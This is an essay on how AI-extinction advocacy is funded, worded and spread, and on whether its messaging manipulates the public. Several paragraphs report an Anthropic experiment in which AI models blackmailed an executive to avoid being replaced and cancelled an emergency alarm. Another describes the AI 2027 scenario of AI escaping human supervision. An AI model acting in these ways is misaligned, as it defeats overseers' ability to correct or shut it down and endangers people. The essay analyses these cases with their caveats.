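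Other signers shared the alarm expressed in the letter. James Koppel told the students that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The sample is small, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply, so it can't be used to work out what share of all signers feared extinction. But it does show that a signature could mean little more than "please pay attention to AI". Anyone who presented the signers as thousands of experts predicting catastrophe was exaggerating. FLI did acknowledge within days that its signers did not all agree with it "a hundred percent".

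The Center for AI Safety avoided much of this ambiguity two months later by asking people to sign a single sentence, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre confirmed names by email or personal contact, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The centre was EA-funded, but many of the scientists who signed had built their reputations well outside the movement.

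People who sign a one-sentence statement about extinction can hardly say they meant only biased software. But the sentence gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent can sign it, as can people who put it at 90 per cent and people who oppose any pause. This vagueness helped the centre assemble a broad coalition, but it also limits what the coalition's existence can prove.

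Later wording has been less careful than the statement itself. The signers agreed that preventing extinction from AI deserves priority alongside preventing nuclear war, which is a view about what governments should work on. But the press release's headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The campaign group ControlAI now opens its website, *Superintelligent AI*, with the claim that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". A reader could easily think the experts consider the two dangers equally large or equally likely, which the statement does not say.

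The organisers said openly in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong, that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as respectable in public debate. A list of eminent names suits that purpose well because it reassures officials and journalists that they will not look foolish for raising the subject, whatever they think of the arguments.

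### A book, a scenario and a film

Neither letter described how a catastrophe would happen. Advocates supplied stories of that kind for a general audience in 2025 and 2026.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The title contains nearly the whole message, which is that superintelligent AI would certainly cause human extinction, whoever built it, and that a worldwide ban is the only sensible response. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce the ban by military attack if necessary. They come from the rationalist community and are far more certain of disaster than Holden Karnofsky was when he chose AI risk as a cause for Open Philanthropy.

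*AI 2027*, also from 2025, is a scenario written as a history of the near future. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, and the blogger Scott Alexander, a long-standing supporter of AI safety charities. The project is therefore at least EA-linked. In the scenario, AI companies use their systems to speed up their own research, and each generation of AI builds a more capable one until people can no longer supervise them. In one ending, the AI kills nearly everyone, while in another people slow down and keep control.

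A story with specific dates lets readers follow an argument that is hard to picture in the abstract, and it lets critics say which step they reject. It can also mislead, because readers tend to think a story is more likely when it has more detail. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told, since more things have to happen.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. In the film, Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and asks experts whether he should bring a child into a world with advanced AI. The cast includes the heads of three AI companies, enthusiasts for faster progress, and researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender who are concerned with present harms. The film's trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

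The film's connection to the movement is indirect. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, points to Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and names no effective altruist as the film's funder. Harris approached the producers after ChatGPT appeared. They watched his talk "The AI Dilemma" and decided to make their next film about AI. His nonprofit has received $500,000 from FLI for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. He appears in the film as a moderate between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, and the film ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website.

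Weiss-Blatt considers the film manipulative because it presents the most frightening predictions first and hardly challenges them. Some milder reviewers also found Roher too gentle with his guests. Weiss-Blatt objects in particular to a claim by Connor Leahy, who works with ControlAI, that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She replies that consumer protection, privacy, employment and civil rights laws already apply to AI products. This is a fair correction of a slogan, but most of those laws cover the use of AI and do not require a company to show that a new system is safe before training it.

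The same few people appear across these productions. Yudkowsky, who wrote the book, is also in the film, along with Kokotajlo from *AI 2027*, Leahy from ControlAI and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Someone who comes across the warning in a cinema, in a bookshop and on YouTube may believe that several unconnected sources have confirmed it.

### Paid work with video creators

Much of the newest effort goes into online video. The clearest figures come from ControlAI, a Britain-based nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. A single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. One of its joint videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick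 Could Stop AI From Killing You". These figures appear in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

The campaign pays creators because their audiences already trust them, and a creator need not share its views. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us, but that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. In unsponsored videos on his personal channel, he has also interviewed critics of the AI companies' claims and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

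FLI runs a larger programme, a "digital media accelerator" launched in 2025. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Not all of the projects concern extinction. Some videos that AI safety groups support explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators and leaves the videos to them. About a dozen experienced video makers, including former climate campaigners and a woman who had posted about romance novels, took an eight-week course that ended in Berkeley in the spring of 2026. During the course they had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born fellow whose audience is about 70 per cent women, talks mainly about jobs. The Inquirer places Frame and ControlAI within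 the AI safety movement but names no funder for either.

At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how he had learned to speak to strangers in bars and airports. Technical terms meant nothing to them, but when he said "I think we might all die", they wanted to know more. Ladish offered this as advice on being understood, and he appears to believe what he said. Still, he had chosen the sentence because of the reaction it got, and he had tested it only on people who could question him on the spot, which viewers of a short video cannot do.

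FLI has also spent $8 million on conventional advertising in key US states, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site. In the advertisements, mothers told of their children's suicides to build support for regulating AI. The campaign, Protect What's Human, also looked for teachers, builders, parents and veterans to appear in videos. The article also reports that the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder turned down a large fee for warning that AI would destroy humanity. A lobbying firm had sent her a finished script, with instructions on how frightened to look, but would not name its client, so it is not known whether the offer came from effective altruists. Opponents of regulation use the same method. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money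 to promote articles friendly to the AI industry.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the audience in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz then changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

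In the main experiment, Anthropic's researchers had AI models manage email for an invented company. A model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. In the most extreme result, the model tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. 虎嗅网 points out that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable way for the model to protect itself, that the rate under normal conditions was zero, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. Weiss-Blatt adds that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts before getting the result.

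The word "murder" most likely refers to another scenario in the same research, in which the executive is trapped in a room with too little oxygen and the model can cancel the alarm that would bring help. Most of the models Anthropic tested cancelled the alarm in at least some runs. No real person was in danger in either test, and Anthropic considered this one even more contrived than the blackmail test.

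Spartz's title therefore had a basis in the research. But a viewer who sees "murder" in a title will picture something much closer to a real crime than a model's choice in an artificial test. Whether the video explains those conditions affects how misleading it is, though many more people see a title than watch to the end. Spartz himself reported the jump in views, and for only one video. He could not know how that video would have done under the old title if YouTube had recommended it more widely.

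*The AI Doc* also uses the blackmail result. When Roher asks whether anyone taught the model to do this, Ladish replies that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt calls this misleading because the researchers had built the situation to produce the behaviour. Ladish is right that nobody had trained the model to blackmail, which is why safety researchers find the result interesting. But his answer leaves out how hard the researchers had to work to get the behaviour, and without that viewers cannot judge what the result implies for the chatbots they use.

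Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over the world, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The Inquirer does not report that any AI safety group paid for the retitled video, so the audience alone may have rewarded the more frightening word. Researchers publish a result with its conditions, and a creator who leaves out the conditions can gain millions of viewers without anyone having planned it.

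### Testing messages on the public

Some advocates plan their wording through message testing, in which they show people several versions of a message and measure which one moves them most. Political parties, charities and advertisers do this routinely.

Two small groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, tested warnings about AI in 2023. *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, summarises two articles by Weiss-Blatt about their work. The groups used surveys to find which descriptions of the danger best convinced people that AI could cause human extinction, and compared the results by age, sex and political party. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Both groups then sent governments proposals for strict limits, such as a ban on training AI systems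 with more than a certain amount of computing power.

Weiss-Blatt concludes that they were manufacturing panic, but the summary supports a more modest finding. Both phrases describe the same supposed danger, and choosing the one an audience understands better is not deceptive in itself. The goal of the tests is more troubling, because a survey designed to find what convinces people of an extinction risk does not show whether the most persuasive phrase gives them an accurate idea of that risk.

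The fullest published test came from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

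Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person had to choose the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. With 15 × 4 = 60 places to fill, a respondent saw each of the 18 messages a little over three times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

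(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

so a score of zero means that people chose it as best and as worst equally often. The advantage of this method is that nobody can call every message important. Its drawback is that somebody who finds all four persuasive must still reject one, so the scores rank the messages without showing how strong any of them is.

Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Mental health did badly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

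Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to three habits of mind. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what could affect them personally. By this reasoning, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then makes people defensive, while the accelerating progress in *AI 2027* seems too unrealistic to take seriously. The authors concede that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI.

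They also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the Center for AI Safety's statement but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blamed a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Search figures are a rough guide, since they follow the news and do not show what people want governments to do.

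Seismic's researchers advise campaigners to start with harms that people already worry about. Public anger about harm to jobs or children could create demand for rules that would also make a catastrophe less likely, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. The researchers warn that the plan might fail if politicians stop at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots, so they urge campaigners to connect each harm to the need for broader regulation.

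It is also unclear whether the messages that did best in the survey would get people to act, because the survey recorded what people said would move them, not whether they signed anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, because many felt it was up to them to retrain.

These results are awkward for critics who say that advocates talk about extinction because fear of it wins support, since it was the weakest of the six themes. A cynical campaign would have dropped the subject, but many advocates keep returning to it, which is easier to understand if they think the danger is real. The results are also awkward for the campaigners, because the paper shows that people who worry mainly about extinction planned to win support by talking about something else. That resembles the earlier habit of introducing effective altruism through malaria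 nets.

The resemblance is only partial. Lost jobs and harm to children are real concerns, and the authors, who published their strategy, do not tell campaigners to hide their worry about extinction. A parent who signs a petition for safety tests out of worry about chatbots gets a rule that also protects children. The parent loses out only if campaigners later abandon child safety for the cause they care about more, or ask for rules that do little for children.

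The advice on using stories is harder to defend. The authors explain that vivid cases make people overestimate how common an event is, an error psychologists call the availability heuristic. They then recommend raising concern about AI with stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice knows that a story may mislead the audience about how often such harm happens, and uses it partly for that reason.

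The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already taking a similar approach, though it may not have read the paper. Its advertisements feature bereaved mothers, and in March 2026 it announced a partnership with the state of Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. It also gathered support for a declaration of AI policy priorities from people as far apart politically as the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The declaration includes the phrase "Keeping Humans In Charge", which signers can support whether they are worried about employers, chatbots or an AI catastrophe.

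## When frightening people counts as manipulation

Whether campaigns like these manipulate their audiences depends partly on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers have not agreed on. They usually place it between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable choice. But plenty of influence between the two is harmless, such as dressing smartly for a job interview.

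*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the problem with a hypothetical example. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his arguments have failed. He could nag her, make her feel guilty or exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan. He could also heighten a fear she already has about the plan until she changes her mind. All of these tactics could reasonably count as manipulation, but that may depend on details the example leaves open.

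Suppose Tonya has been drinking and plans to drive home. If Irving gets her to hand over her keys by describing a fatal crash, few people would accuse him of manipulating her. Now suppose she plans to fly to a new job abroad, and Irving, who wants her to stay near him, keeps talking about plane crashes. He is trying to frighten her in both cases, but in the second he is making a tiny risk seem large.

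### Fitting and inflated fear

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described ideals for beliefs, attention and emotions. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. By this standard, fear is fitting when the danger is real and the fear is roughly proportionate to the danger's likelihood and severity. Fear is inflated when it is stronger than the evidence warrants.

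Calm can also be unwarranted. A company fails this standard if it reassures the public about a danger its own staff take seriously, just as a campaigner fails it by overstating the danger.

Fear can therefore be rational. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that philosophers have long regarded some emotional responses, such as anger at an injustice, as rational. They worry more about propaganda that uses fear to stop people thinking clearly.

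In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voice hinted that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to identify any deception in the advertisement's appeal to fear, yet many writers treat it as a model case of manipulation. He does not think Winston Churchill's wartime speeches or government warnings about smoking are manipulative, although they were also meant to stir emotion.

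Warnings about AI are harder to judge than warnings about smoking. Doctors can count how many smokers die of lung cancer, so anyone can check whether a frightening poster exaggerates. There are no such figures for AI catastrophes, and informed people give very different estimates of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in ten has good reason to be very afraid, and much more reason than someone who puts it at one in a million. The size of the disaster alone can't determine how much fear is justified, because a large enough imagined loss would then justify great fear however improbable it was. Holden Karnofsky rejected similar reasoning, known as "Pascal's mugging".

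### Bypassing reason

On one common view, influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's reasoning. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone want a Coke.

Hardly anything counts as manipulation if this test is applied strictly. None of Irving's tactics would, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. But extending the test to every influence other than argument would include too much. The best-known counterexample is a graphic warning about smoking, which may give smokers no new information and still does not seem manipulative.

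In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) examined a more moderate version, in which manipulators engage people's reasoning but interfere with it. In one of his cases, officials want a law that will consolidate their power and enrich their patrons. They spread alarming statements through friendly media and then present the law as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety, and the law passes with little opposition. Some critics describe AI warnings in similar terms, but the officials' real aim is power, and Gorin leaves open whether they believe in the danger.

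Others think manipulation bypasses reason by being hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that online manipulation means using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Yet people also manipulate each other openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He is obviously trying to make her feel guilty, but it works and she cancels. Klenk also points out that, on the hidden-influence view, a salesman's sly pitch would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it, even though the salesman had done nothing differently.

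### Trickery

Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a form of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous while knowing that Othello's wife is faithful.

Because manipulation is judged by the speaker's standards, someone who raises a false alarm in good faith is not a manipulator. Some philosophers prefer an objective version, which depends on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. On that version, we have to decide how dangerous AI is before we can decide whether a sincere warning about it is manipulative.

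The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed stricter conditions for honest persuasion, which Noggle groups with this account. Speakers should offer the reasons that convinced them, and should arouse only emotions that they feel themselves, from the same cause. A politician who fears that immigrants will become citizens and vote for the other party breaks the second condition by describing them as potential criminals. Dowding holds that a speaker who meets these conditions is not manipulating anyone, but he does not claim that everyone who breaks one is a manipulator.

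The trickery account has trouble explaining why threats and nagging can be manipulative. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. This is plainly manipulative, but he need not deceive her about anything, and her fear may be reasonable. Noggle has since replied that such pressure also works by causing a mistake, because it gets people to act against their better judgement. He and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen debated that reply in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

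### Pressure

The husband's threat fits more easily into an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. On this account, the speaker makes it harder to refuse, but not so hard that no reasonable person would. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best, but takes it to keep the relationship friendly.

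A con artist can manipulate someone into a bad decision purely by misdirection, without making any other choice unpleasant. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore consider it one form of manipulation among several.

### Good reasons and carelessness

Gorin argues that people can manipulate others even with sound arguments, which are sometimes the most effective ones. He imagines a presidential candidate named Green, who is running only to cut greenhouse gas emissions but cannot win on that issue. She asks polling experts what voters care about most and adopts the popular positions, whether or not she agrees with them. She argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were the right ones, and the voters therefore acted on good reasons, Gorin thinks Green manipulated them because she chose her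 arguments only for their effect.

Michael Klenk's account builds on this idea. A speaker manipulates a listener if two conditions hold:

- the speaker aims to get the listener to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- the speaker disregards whether that method reveals to the listener any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A practical test for manipulation is whether the speaker would have chosen another method if this one had not shown the audience a good reason. YouTube's recommendation system fails the test because it offers whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have a reason to watch. Emotional messages can pass, since a picture or a display of feeling may help people notice a reason they had overlooked.

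Klenk first called this fault carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan with great care and are indifferent only to the quality of the reasons they offer. The main difficulty is that the account covers so much. According to Klenk, parents who coax a small child into bed by whatever means will work are manipulating the child, though often permissibly. Calling a message manipulative in this sense is therefore a much weaker accusation than most people intend.

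Cohen doubts that any definition can cover every case, because there is no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary influence. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests proceeding without a definition, by identifying the feature of a message that prompts the complaint of manipulation and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

### Lying, exaggeration, framing and advocacy

People who complain of manipulation often have a more specific fault in mind, such as lying, which means asserting something the speaker believes to be false. Manipulators often lie, and some philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation, but a message can manipulate people without containing any false statements.

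Exaggeration makes something seem bigger, worse or more certain than the speaker thinks it is. An advocate who privately gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance can honestly say that AI could kill everyone, but exaggerates by saying that it will. On Noggle's account this is trickery even if the danger is real, because listeners come away more certain than the speaker thinks they should be. If Olvera is right that many advocates project more certainty than they have, then by this standard those advocates are tricking their listeners, even though their fear is sincere.

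Framing is a choice between true descriptions. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10 per cent die. Gorin describes a doctor who has already decided not to give a 90-year-old woman an expensive treatment, but she insists on having it. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive. She then refuses the treatment, and never learns that the doctor was not going to provide it.

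Defenders of framing reply that a speaker has to present the numbers one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers on a crowded subway train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on the way to an interview. A campaigner who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent could mention both the 10 per cent chance of disaster and the 90 per cent chance of avoiding it, though one figure would still have to come first.

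Advocacy means arguing for one side, usually to people who know that the speaker has taken one. It does not require selfless motives. In Klenk's example, a marketer puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a new medicine. The marketer can avoid manipulating the people who read it without caring about all of their goals. An advocate can still mislead people by choosing which facts to present, especially if a missing fact would reverse their impression.

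### Four kinds of message about AI

Under the pressure account, none of the four kinds of message in the table is manipulative, at least in its simplest form, because a warning describes a harm that the speaker does not impose. A passer-by who shouts that a mugger is coming does not pressure the victim the way the mugger does by demanding money. An advocate could add pressure by shaming anyone who doubts the danger, but that would be a separate tactic. The table shows the result for each message under the other three accounts.

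| Message | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere warning with a stated probability | No | No | Not if the speaker chose it to help people judge |
| A title changed to the most alarming true detail | Possibly, if fear distorts viewers' judgement | Yes, if the creator expects it to mislead | Yes, if only the number of views mattered |
| A paid message with its sponsor hidden | Yes, on the hidden-influence version | Yes, if it is meant to pass as independent | Yes, if the sponsor cares only about the effect |
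| Talk of jobs and children from a campaigner who fears extinction | No, unless a hidden motive counts | No, if the campaigner believes the claims | Yes, if only the test results mattered |

Imagine an advocate who believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, and who says so and explains why. The warning may frighten people badly, but it also gives them a figure to dispute. It meets Dowding's conditions because the advocate shares the fear and holds it for the reasons given. If the true risk is only one in a thousand, the advocate has made a serious error but, by the advocate's own standards, has not tricked anyone. The advocate should add that the figure is a best guess, since an exact number can suggest that someone has measured the risk when nobody has.

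Of the three accounts, only Klenk's could classify this message as manipulative because of the speaker's reason for choosing it. For example, an advocate might state a probability only because a poll found that people consider numbers credible. Outsiders cannot see that motive directly, but they can check whether the advocate keeps using the number after learning that a vaguer phrase persuades more people.

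Drew Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title of his video, and the new word had some basis in Anthropic's research. On Noggle's account, whether such a change is manipulative depends on what the creator expects viewers to believe. A creator who expects them to imagine a real attempt to kill someone is tricking them. The title can also manipulate viewers who form no false belief, if it leads them to give an artificial test more attention than the creator thinks it deserves. But highlighting the test isn't manipulative if the creator honestly considers it the most important finding.

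On Klenk's account, the creator manipulated viewers even without intending to mislead them, by picking the word to get views and not caring whether it helped people understand the danger. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that people can manipulate others by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. By Klenk's reasoning, YouTube's recommendation system may also be manipulative.

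**A paid message with its sponsor hidden.** Viewers can assess the arguments in a video without knowing who paid for it, but the sponsor matters more when they rely on the creator's judgement, as they do when a trusted physicist says AI frightens her. If she is reading a client's script, viewers wrongly believe they are hearing an independent opinion. A sponsor who counts on that belief is tricking them, even if every statement about AI is true. The hidden-influence view supports the same conclusion more directly. Klenk's account is less decisive, because a sponsor might choose sound arguments with care and stay anonymous only to avoid prejudice against its name.

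An account that judges manipulation by the speaker's standards gives no clear answer when the people behind a message disagree. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on a single political advertisement. An advertisement warning about AI might have a donor who sincerely fears extinction, an agency that cares only about the contract, and a presenter who finds the idea silly.

Naming the sponsor removes the false belief, but some paid messages can still do harm. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who does not plan to have children and sees more and more ads for baby products as she nears thirty. She understands exactly how the advertisers have targeted her, but still begins to doubt her choice.

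**A campaigner who fears extinction talks about jobs and children.** The campaigner has found, as the Seismic Foundation did, that people respond more to lost jobs and harm to children than to extinction, and has changed the message accordingly. The new message is probably the least frightening of the four, and every claim in it may be true. Parents have good reason to worry about chatbots, and may have good reason to support safety tests.

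It may nevertheless be the hardest to defend. People who hear a blunt warning about extinction know what the speaker wants them to worry about and can reject it, but a parent who hears only about chatbots cannot tell that the campaigner's main concern is something else. The case closely resembles Gorin's example of Green, a candidate who used polls to find issues that would win support for a different goal. It also breaks Dowding's first condition, because the campaigner's own reasons are not the ones given to the parent. On Noggle's account, the campaigner is not at fault as long as they believe the claims and consider the parent's concern reasonable. They would be at fault if they used stories of rare harm in the hope that parents would think such harm was common.

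A campaigner could reply that this is how people build coalitions, and that democratic politics could hardly work if people had to share the same reasons to campaign together. A trade union may support safety tests to protect jobs, a parents' group to protect children, and an AI researcher to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody expects each of them to give the others' reasons or explain their deepest motive to every audience.

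The reply works well when the campaigner believes that the shared reasons are good and the policy serves them. Safety tests may serve the parents' reasons, whereas Green's voters got climate policies they opposed. The reply is weaker if the campaigner hides a further demand that the parents would reject, such as a worldwide ban on more powerful AI. The campaigner can avoid much of this problem by also mentioning extinction, or at least by answering honestly when asked. Publishing the strategy, as the Seismic Foundation did, helps less, because few people who see the resulting advertisements will read it.

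### Whether high stakes excuse manipulation

A manipulative message is not necessarily wrong. In another version of the story, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Few philosophers would condemn him. Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers plausible. The presumption does not apply in some settings, such as a game in which players trick each other, and in others the need to prevent a great harm can outweigh it.

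An advocate who expects AI to kill everyone might claim the same excuse as Irving, the interrogator who uses manipulation to find a bomb in time. But if manipulation remains objectionable even when there are stronger reasons to use it, people should still prefer an honest method that would work. Irving may have no such method. A campaigner can publish evidence, state a probability and name the campaign's sponsor, though this may persuade fewer people.

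The interrogator also knows there is a bomb. The public is still trying to find out how dangerous AI is, and needs accurate information to do so. A campaigner who distorts that information because the danger is so great assumes the answer to that question. Opponents could use the same excuse if they believed that needless fear of AI would delay cures for deadly diseases.

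## The view that the advocacy manufactures fear

Some critics think that exaggeration and hidden sponsorship account for most of the public's alarm about AI. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made this case at the greatest length, in her newsletter *AI Panic*. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", has made it in politics, and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Ben Goertzel have argued for parts of it. Goertzel takes AI's potential seriously, since he is trying to build machines as intelligent as people, but that work also gives him a stake in the dispute.

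Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. A small, well-funded network shares a speculative belief that AI may kill everyone.
2. The network tests messages about the danger and pays to spread the ones that work.
3. Journalists repeat these messages without telling readers about the network.
4. The public therefore mistakes them for the alarm of independent experts.
5. Frightened politicians pass laws that do more harm than good.

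### Facts and judgements in the argument

The first step combines a fact, that the network is small and has rich backers, with a judgement, that its belief is speculative. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) lists Open Philanthropy, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, among the funders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Whether the belief is speculative depends on how one judges the evidence. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

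Goertzel traces the belief to two of Nick Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine need not have good aims. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a capable system would seek resources whatever its final goal. Both began as theoretical arguments, but researchers have since looked for signs of such behaviour in real systems. Uuk and colleagues found some, though in experiments with serious weaknesses.

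Weiss-Blatt contrasts this belief with dangers that security experts already face. In October 2026, experts using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the code behind about two-thirds of the web, and several European governments shut down websites while they made repairs. She thinks the episode shows that AI's real dangers are mundane and that AI also helps fight them, but she acknowledges that criminals could have found the flaws first. People who fear a catastrophe would count AI's ability to find such flaws as part of the danger.

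The second step is a factual claim that the campaigners' own publications largely confirm. Some groups publish the results of their message tests, and others openly sponsor video creators.

The third step is also factual, but the evidence for it is mixed. Funders did try to influence coverage. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $288,000 for a centre that connects journalists to AI safety experts (Longterm Wiki, *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre*). A month later it recommended $999,000 for an organisation that runs a one-year fellowship for young journalists interested in covering AI (Longterm Wiki, *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*). Crozier (2026) makes a newer version of the charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleging that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn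 the public about AI.

Such money can affect which experts a reporter calls and who gets to report on AI. But reporters at Politico and the Washington Examiner uncovered much of what outsiders know about the network, so the funding does not show that the press has concealed it.

The fourth step concerns what the audience believes, which a survey could measure. The step also implies that the alarmed experts are not really independent, which is untrue of some of the most prominent. Geoffrey Hinton made his name in neural networks long before effective altruism existed. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

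The last step is a forecast and a value judgement. Ng argued in 2023 that lobbyists were using the fear of extinction to promote laws that would badly hurt open-source AI. Sacks thinks that stricter rules would make the United States less competitive. Both harms could be real. But whether a law does more harm than good depends partly on how much danger it averts, so anyone who calls the laws bad has to take a view on the risk.

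The word "manufactured" is ambiguous. It can mean that people organised to spread an alarm, or that the alarm has no basis. The first can be true without the second, as when campaigners organised public concern about lead in paint, which was poisonous. Even if every factual claim in the argument is true, the five steps support the first meaning much better than the second.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

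The critics' main recent example is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of text. On the evening of September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, as the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*.

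Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Fortune (2026), he also predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power.

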